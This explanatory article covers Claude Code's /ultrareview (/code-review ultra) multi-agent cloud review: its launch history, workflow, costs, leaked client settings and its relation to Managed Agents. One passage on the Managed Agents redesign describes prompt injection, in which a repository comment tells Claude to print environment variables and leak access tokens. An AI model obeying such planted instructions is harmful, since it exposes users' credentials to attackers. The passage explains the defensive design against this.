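# Claude Code's /ultrareview and parallel agent review on Anthropic's cloud

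## What /ultrareview is and when it appeared

/ultrareview is a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool built on its Claude language models. When a programmer runs the command, Claude Code sends their code changes to Anthropic's servers, where several AI agents look for bugs at the same time and check each other's findings. Some minutes later, a list of bugs appears in the programmer's terminal, each with its location in the code and an explanation. Anthropic released the command on 16 April 2026 and has since renamed it /code-review ultra. /ultrareview still works as an alias, and the feature is still called "ultrareview".

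### The terms, and a bug that is easy to miss

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of their saved versions. To work without disturbing everyone else, a programmer makes a branch, a separate series of versions that starts as a copy of the main code. A diff shows the lines that differ between two versions. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. In code review, colleagues read the diff and comment on it before anyone accepts the proposal.

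For an example of what reviewers are up against, Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates*, set up a small inventory program and planted faults in a diff. One of them was a deleted stock check. In a few lines of illustrative Python the change amounts to this, with a minus sign in front of each deleted line:

```
  def take_stock(conn, item, wanted):
      have = read_quantity(conn, item)
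-     if have < wanted:
-         raise ValueError(f"insufficient stock: {have} < {wanted}")
      save_quantity(conn, item, have - wanted)
      return have - wanted
```

Before the change, a request for 100 units of an item with 5 in stock stopped with an error. After the change, it goes through and the database records a stock of −95. Every remaining line is correct, and someone skimming the diff could mistake the deletion for tidying. The program still works for any order the warehouse can fill, so a test that tries only ordinary orders would pass. Claude's local review command caught the fault and confirmed the −95 by running the new code against a real database.

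That was an easy catch, since the fault had been planted in a tiny repository. Anthropic reports a less artificial catch from its own work. A one-line change to a live service, of the kind that normally gets quick approval, would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

The reviewers are agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as a file editor or a shell (a program for running commands), and use each result to choose the next step until the task is done. A model cannot open a file by itself, so it needs a harness, a program that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and manages its input. Claude Code is a harness.

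An agent can also start a subagent, which is another agent with its own context window (the text it can reason from). A subagent with a fresh context has not read the reasoning that produced the code, so that reasoning cannot bias it towards the author's view of the change.

Ultrareview runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure, an isolated environment where an agent can execute programs and edit files without affecting anything outside it. A local review runs in the developer's own session. "Local" refers to the harness, files and commands, since the Claude model runs on a remote server in both cases.

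### Why Anthropic built AI reviewers

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that reviewers used to keep up without any special arrangement because experienced engineers could read new code faster than their junior colleagues could write it. Coding agents can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before. Work therefore piles up at review, where someone has to become confident that a change is right.

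Anthropic gave the same reason when it announced its first AI review service in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled in a year, and review had become a bottleneck. Customers reported much the same problem, with many pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic says that before the service existed, only 16% of its own pull requests drew substantive review comments.

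Both figures are less reliable than they look. Anthropic does not explain how it measures code output, and a pull request may draw no comments because nothing is wrong with it. The company also sells the tool that writes the extra code and the tools that check it. Still, if output per engineer triples and engineers spend the same hours reading at the same speed, each line gets about a third of the attention it used to.

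The pressure has grown since. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code. Paddo's blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) relays Anthropic's figures that between June and September, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share later reverted (undone after merging) fell by more than 40%. These figures cover the Claude Code team's whole process, including its tests and security checks, so they are weak evidence of ultrareview's own effect.

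Anthropic's stated aim has shifted too. In March it presented AI review as a way to help human reviewers cover the code being shipped, and left approval to people. In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) gave the team's target as the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. For this team at least, AI review had become partly a way to reduce the time people spend reviewing.

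### How the command came about

The groundwork dates from 20 October 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code on the web as a research preview, an early version that it may still change. Developers could connect a GitHub repository, describe a task in the browser and leave Claude to work on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025), each task ran in its own sandbox on Anthropic-managed infrastructure, with limits on the files and network addresses it could reach.

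Code Review followed on 9 March 2026, for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans. When a pull request opens on GitHub, the service sends a group of agents to search it for bugs in parallel. It then filters out false positives and posts the results as comments. Ultrareview used broadly the same division of labour five weeks later.

Three launches came close together in April. On 8 April, Anthropic put Managed Agents into public beta. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* describes it as a set of programming interfaces for building and running agents in the cloud, with the harness and sandboxing supplied. Early users included Notion, Asana and Sentry, whose agents' work ranged from writing patches to drafting presentations. Routines followed on 14 April. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine as a saved Claude Code task that runs on a schedule, after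 a call from another program, or in response to an event on GitHub. One suggested use was to run a team's own review checklist whenever somebody opens a pull request.

Anthropic released /ultrareview on 16 April in Claude Code version 2.1.111, two days after routines. The *Changelog* describes the command as running "parallel multi-agent analysis and critique" in the cloud. Another Claude Code command, /ultraplan, which refines a plan before Claude starts coding, was already using remote sessions by 10 April. Anthropic announced /ultrareview in the same post as its new model Claude Opus 4.7 and offered Pro and Max subscribers three free reviews each. A day later, version 2.1.113 made reviews launch faster and added a count of changed lines to the dialog shown before a review.

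In its notes for launch week, Anthropic placed ultrareview's parallel reviewers on Claude Code on the web. Readers could easily mistake ultrareview for part of Managed Agents, which came out shortly before it and looks similar from the outside. The same notes describe "an adversarial critique pass over each finding". The current documentation makes the stronger claim that every reported finding has been independently reproduced, which requires making the bug happen rather than only arguing that it exists.

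The following week's notes, Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), describe the command as "now in public research preview" and recommend it before merging critical changes, such as those to authentication or data migrations. It is unclear what changed that week, because Anthropic had already offered the command to Pro and Max users on 16 April, though a gradual rollout would explain the later notice.

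On 23 September 2026 Anthropic declared Claude Code on the web generally available and renamed it cloud sessions. Ultrareview runs on cloud sessions, but in its documentation on 28 November Anthropic still labelled it a research preview and warned that the feature, its price and its availability might change. Details that were right in April may therefore be wrong now.

### How /ultrareview became /code-review ultra

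The new name came from changes to Claude Code's other review commands, which Anthropic records in its release notes. On 28 April Anthropic added `claude ultrareview`, a form of the command for scripts and automated build systems. On 21 May it renamed an existing command, /simplify, to /code-review and changed its purpose to finding correctness bugs at a chosen level of effort. (/simplify returned a week later as a separate clean-up command.) Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) shows /code-review with settings such as /code-review high and doesn't mention the cloud. By 10 June /code-review had an "ultra" option, which launched the cloud review.

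The newsletter This week in Claude's *Fable 5 becomes standard on Max plans* (2026) dates the full ladder to an announcement of 16 July. Until then, /code-review had run one fixed prompt whatever the effort setting. Now each level got its own method:

- Low makes a single fast pass over the diff.
- Medium reads the changed code in context, makes several passes and verifies every finding.
- High gives the searching and the verifying to subagents with fresh contexts.
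- Xhigh also looks for damage outside the change itself.
- Ultra sends a fleet of reviewer agents to the cloud and independently reproduces every finding.

A local review at a high setting already uses several agents and checks its findings. Ultra uses more agents, checks the findings more strictly and runs on Anthropic's cloud.

Ishikawa traces the changes to a third command, /review. It adopted the same engine as /code-review medium in version 2.1.186, returned to a quick single pass in version 2.1.202, and became an alias for /code-review on 6 August in version 2.1.223. A spring tutorial that recommends /review therefore describes a different tool from the one the command runs today. Anthropic still used the older name for the cloud review, /ultrareview, in a release note of 30 October.

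### Four products that readers confuse

The names are easy to confuse. "Code Review" with capitals is the GitHub service, /code-review is the local command, and /code-review ultra is the cloud review. A single documentation page, Anthropic's *Code Review*, covers the first two. The comparison includes Managed Agents only because people mistake it for the system that runs the others.

| | Who starts it | Where it runs | What comes back |
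| - | - | - | - |
| Local /code-review | The developer, or Claude when the developer asks for a review | In the developer's own Claude Code session, normally as a background subagent | Findings in the conversation; on request, fixes to the files or comments on the pull request |
| Ultrareview (/code-review ultra) | The developer, with an explicit command | In a cloud session on Anthropic's infrastructure | Verified findings in the developer's session; on request, one plain comment on the pull request |
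| Code Review | GitHub activity such as a new pull request or a push, or a person who comments "@claude review" | On Anthropic's infrastructure | Comments on the affected lines, ranked by severity, and a summary |
| Managed Agents | A developer's own program, through Anthropic's API | On Anthropic's infrastructure, with the option of sandboxes on the customer's own systems | Whatever the developer built the agent to produce |

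Code Review runs automatically on a repository once an organisation's owner has switched on an automatic trigger for it. A user chooses when to run ultrareview, and each review costs extra after the free runs. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* recommends it for substantial changes just before a merge, and the local command for quick feedback while working. None of the three reviewers approves a change or blocks a merge by default.

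Despite their similar names, Code Review and the local /code-review command can also follow different instructions. A team can add a REVIEW.md file to its repository to tell Code Review which problems to flag and how severely to rate them. The local command does not read that file, so the two may flag different problems in the same diff or rate them differently.

The command /code-review ultra runs a local review in the session instead of an ultrareview for developers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's zero-data-retention option. Any findings attributed to "ultrareview" on these setups come from the local review.

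## How a review runs, from command to findings

Suppose a programmer has rewritten the ordering part of the small inventory program on a branch called `new-orders`, changing 600 lines across 12 files. They have committed most of the work, which saves it as versions in the repository's history. They have left one edit uncommitted and forgotten to add one new file to Git, the program that keeps the history. They open Claude Code in the project's folder and type `/code-review ultra`.

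By default, the review covers all differences between the current branch and the repository's default branch (usually `main`), including uncommitted edits. According to Anthropic's documentation of 28 November 2026, the programmer can also compare against another branch (as in `/code-review ultra develop`), a tag or an earlier commit.

Users can also add a remark, such as "check my auth changes", but the agents still review the whole branch. Claude Code shows the remark in the launch dialog, and when the findings arrive, Claude relates them to the remark.

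### Checks before the launch

Since a change Anthropic made on 30 October, /ultrareview first checks that the user trusts the folder, and only then runs Git. A folder's Git configuration can name other programs for Git to start, so even asking for a diff could run a stranger's code.

Claude Code next checks the size of the change. By default, a branch review can cover up to 500 changed files and 8,000 changed lines, and `new-orders` is well within both limits. When a branch is too big, Claude Code stops and shows the limits, the size of the diff and the files with the most changed lines. A programmer can then see, for instance, that one machine-generated file accounts for most of the excess.

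Claude Code also looks for cases in which there is nothing to compare:

- When the diff is empty, it names the branch or commit it used for the comparison and suggests a way out, such as switching to the branch that holds the work.
- A repository with a single commit has no earlier version, so ultrareview offers to review every file. If Git isn't tracking some of the files yet, Claude Code stops and asks the programmer to add the ones they want reviewed.
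- When a branch shares no history with the default branch, ultrareview offers to review every file that Git tracks.

The size limits apply to these whole-repository reviews as well, so they only work for small projects.

The programmer must also sign in with a claude.ai account, because an Anthropic API key alone can't start a cloud session. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, get a local review when they run the command. Those that manage their own encryption keys can't run ultrareview and have to start a local review themselves.

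If there are no problems, a dialog shows the number of files and lines in the review, the free runs left and the estimated cost. The review starts once the programmer confirms.

### What Claude Code uploads

Claude Code packs the repository into a bundle, a file that holds Git history, and uploads it to a sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. Ultrareview follows Anthropic's general rules for sending a local repository to a cloud session, so the bundle of an ordinary clone contains the history of every branch and any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks.

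The upload is therefore far larger than the 600 changed lines. The reviewers need the rest because a diff often doesn't show whether a change is a bug. Deleting the stock check from `take_stock` would be harmless if all the code that calls it already checked the stock. An agent can only find that out by reading that code.

The bundle leaves out anything that Git doesn't track, so it doesn't include the programmer's forgotten file. The reviewers will see code that calls functions in a file they don't have, and they may well report that as a bug. Running `git add` on the file before the review prevents this. Except on native Windows, Claude Code also leaves out some uncommitted edits to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys.

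A bundle must be under 100 MB. If the repository is larger, Claude Code tries bundling only the current branch, and then a snapshot of the files without their history. Each step leaves the agents less history to consult. If the snapshot is also too large, Claude Code suggests reviewing a pull request instead.

This limit is separate from the limits on the diff, so a three-line fix in an enormous repository passes the diff check but can still fail at the upload.

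On macOS and Linux, the upload needs Git 2.31 or later and fails from inside a submodule (a repository nested in another one).

### How the agents search and check

Once the sandbox has the code, a fleet of reviewer agents explores the change in parallel. Anthropic says every bug is "independently reproduced and verified" before it reaches the programmer. In its launch-week notes, Anthropic called this verification stage an "adversarial critique pass", which suggests that an agent tries to disprove findings.

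The inventory program can illustrate the difference between suspecting a bug and reproducing it. Say a reviewer agent notices that `take_stock` no longer checks the stock. An agent that wants to confirm the problem could write a short test:

```
conn = make_test_database({"bolt": 5})
take_stock(conn, "bolt", 100)
print(read_quantity(conn, "bolt"))    # prints -95
```

The result doesn't depend on whether the first agent reasoned well. Anyone who runs the three lines gets −95.

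Suppose another reviewer suspects that a customer could increase the stock by ordering −10 bolts. The checking agent reads the order form's code and finds that it rejects negative numbers before `take_stock` runs. The agent can't make the bug happen through the program, so the suspected bug is not reported to the programmer.

A third suspected bug is real but harder to reproduce, because an agent needs two database connections and the right timing to trigger it. If two customers each order the last five bolts at the same instant, both calls can read a stock of 5 before either saves the new figure. Both orders then succeed, and the shop has sold ten bolts.

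If Anthropic applies its rule literally, ultrareview will drop a bug like this whenever the checking agent fails to trigger it. The same goes for bugs that depend on a payment provider or on production data that the sandbox lacks. A strict rule keeps out false alarms but also drops some real bugs, and experiments are needed to measure how many of each it removes in practice.

Anthropic hasn't published what it counts as a reproduction. It also hasn't published the agents' prompts, how the agents divide the work, or how many a review uses today.

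Third-party guides fill some of these gaps with guesses or invention. Claude Directory's *Ultrareview for Claude Code* lists specialist agents for security, correctness, architecture, style and tests. *Claude Code /ultrareview Command* gives a different list, which includes performance and error handling but not style. Both guides present their lists as fact, but the lists can't both be right.

A style specialist would be an odd choice, since Anthropic says the results focus on real bugs "rather than style suggestions". An architecture specialist is more plausible, because *Claude Opus 4.7*, the Anthropic announcement that introduced the command, mentions "design issues" alongside bugs.

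The guides may have borrowed the idea from Code Review, the separate GitHub service. Anthropic says each Code Review agent looks for a different class of issue. Ultrareview may well work the same way, but Anthropic hasn't said so.

### While the review runs, and when it ends

A review typically takes 5 to 15 minutes. It runs in the background, so the programmer can keep working in the same session, and /tasks shows its progress. When the review finishes, the verified findings arrive as a notification, and the programmer can ask Claude to fix any of them.

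If a programmer stops a review early, Claude Code archives the cloud session and returns no partial findings, even if the agents had already confirmed several bugs. A programmer who signs in to another Claude account during a review can no longer follow it, though it may still finish under the first account. If it is still running when they sign back in to the first account, they can resume the conversation and follow the review again.

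### Reviewing a pull request

The programmer could instead push `new-orders` to GitHub, open a pull request and type `/code-review ultra 1234`, where 1234 is the pull request's number. The sandbox then clones the code from GitHub, and Claude Code uploads nothing from the programmer's machine. The GitHub account the programmer has connected to Claude must be able to read the repository.

The two routes can cover different code. A pull request contains only what the programmer has pushed, so a review of it would miss the uncommitted edit in the example. If a programmer fixes a bug locally and reruns the pull-request review before pushing the fix, the review will cover the old code.

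Because there is no bundle, this route also avoids the 100 MB limit, but the limits on the diff still apply. If a pull request is too large, Claude Code reports the number of files and lines but doesn't list the largest files.

The route works only for repositories on github.com. In October Anthropic also listed GitHub Enterprise Server, which organisations host themselves, but by 28 November it was telling those users to review a local branch instead.

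### Running ultrareview from a script

Many teams have a build system that runs tests automatically whenever somebody proposes a change. The script form of the command, `claude ultrareview`, suits such systems because it needs no conversation with Claude:

```
claude ultrareview                # review the current branch
claude ultrareview 1234           # review pull request 1234
claude ultrareview origin/main    # compare with a chosen base
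```

The command waits for the cloud review to finish and then prints the findings. With the option `--json` it prints them as structured data that another program can read. When it ends, it returns a number, the exit code, which tells the script how the run went:

- 0 means that the review finished, whether or not it found any bugs.
- 1 means that the review failed to start, broke down, ran out of time or came to an early stop, or that the user hasn't trusted the folder.
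- 130 means that the user interrupted the command with Ctrl-C, except at the question about trust, where this gives 1.

Build systems normally treat exit code 0 as success, so a script that checks only the exit code would pass a change in which ultrareview had confirmed ten bugs. To block a merge, the script has to read the findings and apply its own rules for which ones matter.

According to Anthropic's October documentation, the command waits up to 45 minutes by default. If it times out or the user interrupts it, the findings never reach the terminal, although the review may continue in the cloud. Running the command again starts a second review, which uses another free run or incurs another charge. A script that automatically retries failed steps could therefore result in two charges for one change.

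In an interactive session, the programmer sees a cost estimate and confirms it, but running the command in a script counts as agreeing to the charge. At the typical price of $5 to $25 per review, a team that reviewed 40 pull requests a month from scripts would spend about $200 to $1,000 a month.

No one is present in an automated job to confirm that the folder is trusted, so the command also needs the `--trust-workspace` option. For a pull request from a stranger, Anthropic recommends running the command from a branch the team already trusts. The stranger's code then goes from GitHub to the sandbox without reaching the team's machine.

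Claude Code's older way to run a single request from a script, `claude -p`, doesn't suit ultrareview because it launches the cloud review and exits before the findings arrive. If the review would cost money, `claude -p` stops without launching it.

Anthropic says that Claude doesn't start an ultrareview on its own, but the documentation also covers Claude running `claude ultrareview` for the user through its shell tool. In that case, Claude Code won't review a whole repository, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't treat an agent's command as equal to a person's consent.

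### Posting the findings on GitHub

By default, only the person who ran the review sees the findings. If they are reviewing a pull request, they can also post the findings to it by choosing that option in the launch dialog or adding `--post` to the script command. The choice applies only to that run.

The findings then appear as one comment under the user's name, with a closing note that Claude Code generated it. The comment doesn't count as a GitHub review. An interactive session has to stay open until the review ends, or Claude Code posts nothing.

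The user agrees to publish the findings before the review has produced them. Anthropic's servers post the stored results directly, so a mistaken finding would appear under the user's name before they had read it. A user who wants to check the findings first can run the review without posting, then copy the useful ones into a comment.

### What a review costs

Each account on a Pro, Max or Ultra plan gets a one-time allotment of three free reviews. After that, a review typically costs $5 to $25, depending on the size of the change. Users pay for these reviews with usage credits, which are charged on top of their subscription, and must turn on usage credits before Claude Code will start a paid review.

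A Pro subscriber who runs eight reviews gets the first three free and pays $5 to $25 for each of the other five, or about $25 to $125 in total.

A free run counts as used once the cloud session starts, even if the user stops the review or it fails. If one of the three free runs were lost this way, a user who wanted eight completed reviews would have to pay for six, at a total of about $30 to $150. A paid review that stops early is billed only for the part that ran, but the user gets no findings.

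The upper cost estimate has risen since spring. *Claude Ultrareview Docs 2026 04 19* (2026), jc-aiwiki's notes on the documentation from 19 April, gives $5 to $20 per review, as does the April blog post *Ultrareview*. The expected duration was 5 to 10 minutes in April and is now 5 to 15. Reviews may have become more thorough, or Anthropic may have corrected estimates that were too low. For comparison, Anthropic puts the average Code Review at $15 to $25 and 20 minutes.

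### What the leaked client code shows

Some further detail about the agents comes from Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic published by mistake. The security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered the leak on 31 March 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 shipped with a source map, a debugging file that links a finished program to its original source code.

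The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Copies spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic confirmed the leak to Nolan (*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026) and attributed it to human error in packaging the release. The company said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

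The command was already in the code when it leaked, 16 days before Anthropic released /ultrareview. Axios noted that the archive contained dozens of features that looked finished but hadn't shipped. AllThings.How's *Claude Code ultrareview* is consistent with this, as it lists 2.1.86 as the oldest version that can run the command once Anthropic enables it from its servers.

*source dump of claude code*, a copy posted on the site Tangled, includes the part of Claude Code that launches an ultrareview. The copy's files for the command carry no date, though the March leak is the likely origin. They belong to the client, the program on the programmer's machine. The client passes a few settings to another program in the cloud, which starts and directs the agents. These were the settings in spring:

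| Setting | Default | Highest value accepted |
| - | - | - |
| Agents in the fleet | 5 | 20 |
| Time for the search | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time for any one agent | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time for the whole run | 22 minutes | 27 minutes |

Anthropic could change all four from its servers without releasing a new version of Claude Code, so they may have changed even before the launch. A value above the ceiling reverted to the default, so a review set to use 21 agents would have run with 5.

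The time limits exist because of a bug. According to a programmer's comment, when the client sent no settings, the cloud program used its own defaults of 60 minutes for the run and two minutes for each agent. Two minutes was too short for the verifiers, the agents that check findings. The program killed them before they finished and started replacements, which also ran out of time, and this could repeat endlessly.

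The client stopped waiting for results after 30 minutes. The cloud program needed about three minutes at the end to put the findings together, so Anthropic capped the rest of the run at 27 minutes.

The comment is the best public evidence of how verification worked. It shows that in spring Anthropic used a dedicated type of agent for checking, that these agents ran as separate processes with their own time limit, and that a check could take longer than two minutes. The verifiers may have taken that long because they were running code to reproduce bugs, but reading and reasoning alone could take as long.

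Another comment describes ultrareview as a "lite" review that bypasses the program handling GitHub-triggered reviews, and so doesn't receive that program's settings. The client code also uses an internal name that appears in the output Anthropic documents for Code Review. Ultrareview and Code Review are therefore probably related, but they may not divide the work between agents in the same way.

Comments like these can be out of date. One at the top of the launch file describes cloning from GitHub as the only working route and lists uploading local changes as unfinished, but code further down the same file already does the upload. The settings in the table are more reliable evidence than the comments because the program used them.

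Some of the billing code may be out of date too. The client let Team and Enterprise customers through without checking for free runs because, according to a code comment, their plans included ultrareview. According to Anthropic's current documentation, which mentions free runs only for Pro, Max and Ultra, customers pay for every other review with usage credits.

In the leaked code, the client created a session in Claude Code on the web (now called cloud sessions) to review either a branch or a pull request. The session ran in a ready-made code review environment, so organisations didn't have to set up their own. The client kept checking the session for results and passed them to the programmer's conversation.

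The command's short description in the menu named Claude Code on the web and linked to its documentation. According to a comment in *source dump of claude code*, Anthropic's legal department wanted users to see the name and the link before they started a review. The choice of name is evidence against ultrareview running on Managed Agents, which is a different product.

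## Whether /ultrareview runs on Managed Agents

Anthropic hasn't said publicly that ultrareview runs on Managed Agents. According to its documentation, the feature runs on cloud sessions, which are part of Claude Code. Remarks by Anthropic staff suggest that cloud sessions and Managed Agents share at least some internal infrastructure.

### Why Anthropic took its first design apart

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, divides the service into a harness, a sandbox and a session. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened in a run.

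At first Anthropic put all three in one container, an isolated environment that holds a program and the files it needs. Claude could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design connections between separate services.

The log was stored inside the container, so a crash destroyed the whole session. When a container froze, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, they had to open a shell inside the container. Because containers often held users' data, Anthropic says it was essentially unable to debug them.

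The harness was also built on the assumption that everything Claude worked on was in its container. Customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The design was also a security risk because code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the credentials. An attacker could use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a comment in a repository could tell Claude to print its environment variables. If Claude obeyed, the attacker could get access tokens and use them to start new sessions. Anthropic could have given the tokens narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them.

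Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the container and stored the log separately from both. The harness now calls a container like any other tool, through `execute`, which takes a tool's name and an input and returns text. Credentials stay out of the agent's reach. For Git, the system uses a repository's token to clone the code during setup, then configures the connection so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Credentials for many other tools are stored in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when Claude calls one of those tools.

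### Recovering from a crash

Suppose a developer has built their own review agent on Managed Agents, and it is investigating the deleted stock check in the inventory program. Claude asks to run a test that is already in the repository, but the container has just died. In outline, the harness makes these calls:

```
execute("shell", "python test_stock.py")    # returns an error
provision({resources})                      # builds a new container
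execute("shell", "python test_stock.py")    # returns -95
```

The harness treats the dead container as a failed tool call and passes the error to Claude. If Claude retries, the system builds a new container from a standard recipe. The conversation continues because the harness and the log were both outside the container. A file Claude wrote during the session might be missing from the new container, but the log would still hold the tool call that wrote it.

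Now suppose that the harness crashes instead. While it was running, it recorded each step in the log with a call named `emitEvent`. A replacement can pick up from there:

```
wake(sessionId)          # starts a new harness
getSession(sessionId)    # retrieves the log
```

The new harness continues from the last recorded event. If the log already contains the −95, Claude doesn't need to run the test again. If the old harness stopped after running the test but before recording the result, the log won't show whether the test finished. Repeating a test is usually harmless, but a developer would have to guard against repeating a command such as one that charges a customer's card.

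The log also helps with long tasks. When a conversation outgrows Claude's context window, a harness usually shortens it by summarising or deleting older material, which risks losing details needed later. In Managed Agents, the full record stays in the log, and the harness can fetch any part of it with `getEvents`.

### Why sessions start faster

In the first design, every session had to build a container, clone the repository and start the program before Claude could produce anything, even if Claude only answered a question. With the harness outside the container, Claude can start reasoning as soon as the harness has read the log. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the container starts up in the meantime, and sessions that never run a tool skip this step.

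Anthropic measures the gain in time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and Claude producing its first piece of text. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Bhat and He (2026) repeat these percentages in *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces*. Anthropic hasn't published the actual waits, the tasks it measured or the number of sessions.

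Slow starts matter most when many agents start at once, because a job that needs all their results has to wait for the last one. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of a slow start, the chance that at least one of five starts slowly is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 agents it is about 64%. The real chances may be lower, since slow starts probably cluster at busy times.

For code review, the gain would be smaller than the percentages suggest. Reviewer agents need the code almost immediately, so they can't skip the container. A review takes minutes, and saving 30 seconds at the start of a ten-minute review would shorten it by only 5%. The figures are for Managed Agents, so we can't infer from them how quickly an ultrareview starts.

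### Several agents in one session

When Managed Agents launched in April, developers had to request access to its feature for coordinating several agents. Anthropic opened the feature to all Managed Agents developers in early May. Tarre (2026) reported the change on 8 May in *Anthropic adds dreaming & multiagent tools for Claude*.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that splits a job among specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools. Netflix, for example, built an agent that goes through the logs of hundreds of software builds in parallel batches and picks out recurring problems.

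Each agent has its own thread, or conversation history, but they all share one sandbox and its files. For the inventory program, a lead agent could ask one specialist to examine the order form and another to examine the database code. If one specialist temporarily edited `take_stock` to try out an idea, the other's tests would run against the edited version.

The feature has grown since May, when Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* documentation covered only helpers that the developer had defined in advance. In the current version, described in Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the lead agent can also define helpers itself and write workflows, which are programs that run many agents in phases and combine their results. A workflow could send one agent through each of the 12 changed files and then have a second agent check every file for anything the first missed.

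The current limits are:

- Delegation goes one level deep, so a specialist can't bring in specialists of its own.
- A session can have at most 25 helper threads at a time, including idle ones. Threads that belong to a workflow don't count towards this limit.
- A developer can list up to 20 different agents for direct delegation and another 20 for workflows. The lead agent can run several copies of the same one.

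A developer could instead start a separate session for each reviewer, which would give each its own sandbox. Anthropic's *Reference* lists a limit of 300 requests a minute for creating sessions and similar resources, far more than one review needs.

The client code from spring also sets a limit of 20, on the number of agents running in an ultrareview. The Managed Agents limit counts different agent definitions instead, so the matching number isn't a sign of a shared system.

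### The evidence for a connection

The two products launched eight days apart, and both run Claude agents in sandboxes that Anthropic manages. Anthropic had just finished a general service for running agents and would have had good reason to use it for ultrareview. But companies often release several products in the same month, and Anthropic had been running Claude Code in the cloud since October 2025, so it already had another system that could host ultrareview.

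The two services also share concepts. A Managed Agents developer sets up an environment, with its software and network rules, and starts sessions in it. Cloud sessions also run in saved environments with network settings. Both keep the conversation history after the machine that runs the commands is gone. Organisations with zero data retention can't use cloud sessions, and they can use Managed Agents only in its self-hosted form. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that Managed Agents is restricted because it stores conversations and outputs on Anthropic's servers by design. Any service that lets people return to an agent's work later would need to store something similar, so the two services could have these similarities even if they were built separately.

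The features of Claude Code and Managed Agents are also converging. Claude Code now has its own workflows, which run agents through a series of phases in the background, much as Managed Agents does.

Near the end of its engineering post, Anthropic calls Claude Code "an excellent harness" and says that Managed Agents "can accommodate" it alongside more specialised ones. Anthropic is describing what the design allows, not announcing that Claude Code runs on the service, and the passage doesn't mention cloud sessions or ultrareview.

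The most direct evidence comes from two interviews with Angela Jiang and Katelyn Lesse, who lead product and engineering for Anthropic's developer platform. In Every's podcast *The Secrets of Claude's Platform From the Team Who Built It* (8 May 2026), the host worried that new features would reach Claude Code before Managed Agents. Jiang or Lesse replied that "all of our first party products are built directly on the same platform". The speaker expected the products to diverge less over time and said Claude Code "might sit on top of the same infrastructure". The automatic transcript doesn't label the speakers, but tomwong001's *Code with Claude* attributes the answer to Lesse.

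The remark is strong evidence that Anthropic's products share something with what it sells to developers. It is much weaker evidence about Managed Agents in particular, because "platform" also includes the Messages API, the basic interface through which a program sends text to Claude and gets a reply. Managed Agents is built on that API, but an ultrareview could use the platform just by calling the model through it directly. The word "might" also leaves open whether Claude Code had moved to the same infrastructure by May.

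In the second interview, Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Lesse says that the platform team also runs Anthropic's internal product infrastructure, and calls the team "the layer that our apps build on top of internally". She explains that Anthropic's engineers and its customers kept solving the same problems, such as starting sandboxes safely and storing sessions so they could resume. Managed Agents came out of packaging those solutions. Jiang adds that the team wants internal and external developers to have the same building blocks.

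If so, Managed Agents may have inherited some ideas or code from Anthropic's earlier cloud products, possibly including Claude Code on the web, although people usually assume the reverse. In the Every interview, one of the two says Anthropic had built cloud agents enough times to be "done building this for ourselves" and wanted to do it once, for everyone.

Claude Tag, a product that lets an organisation's staff call on Claude in Slack, is another possible link. Anthropic says that Claude Tag runs on the same cloud infrastructure as cloud sessions. In *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the engineering post, listed what Claude Tag needed to work for hours unattended, including the separation of harness and sandbox, and said that Anthropic had built Managed Agents with such needs in mind. Martin didn't say that Claude Tag runs on Managed Agents, but if it does, cloud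 sessions probably share infrastructure with Managed Agents too.

### The evidence for a separate system

None of these sources names ultrareview as a user of Managed Agents. Anthropic says in its ultrareview documentation that users need a claude.ai account because the review "runs as a cloud session". The documentation for cloud sessions lists ultrareview as a related feature. The leaked client code also launched reviews through Claude Code on the web. Documentation can simplify, but the client code had to work, so their agreement is good evidence that Claude Code on the web receives the request.

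A warning in the documentation also suggests that cloud sessions have a different internal design from Managed Agents. Anthropic warns that even when a session has no network access, Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's API, and that data could leave the session's virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) through that connection. The warning makes sense only if Claude Code, the harness, is running inside that machine, whereas in Managed Agents the harness runs outside the sandbox.

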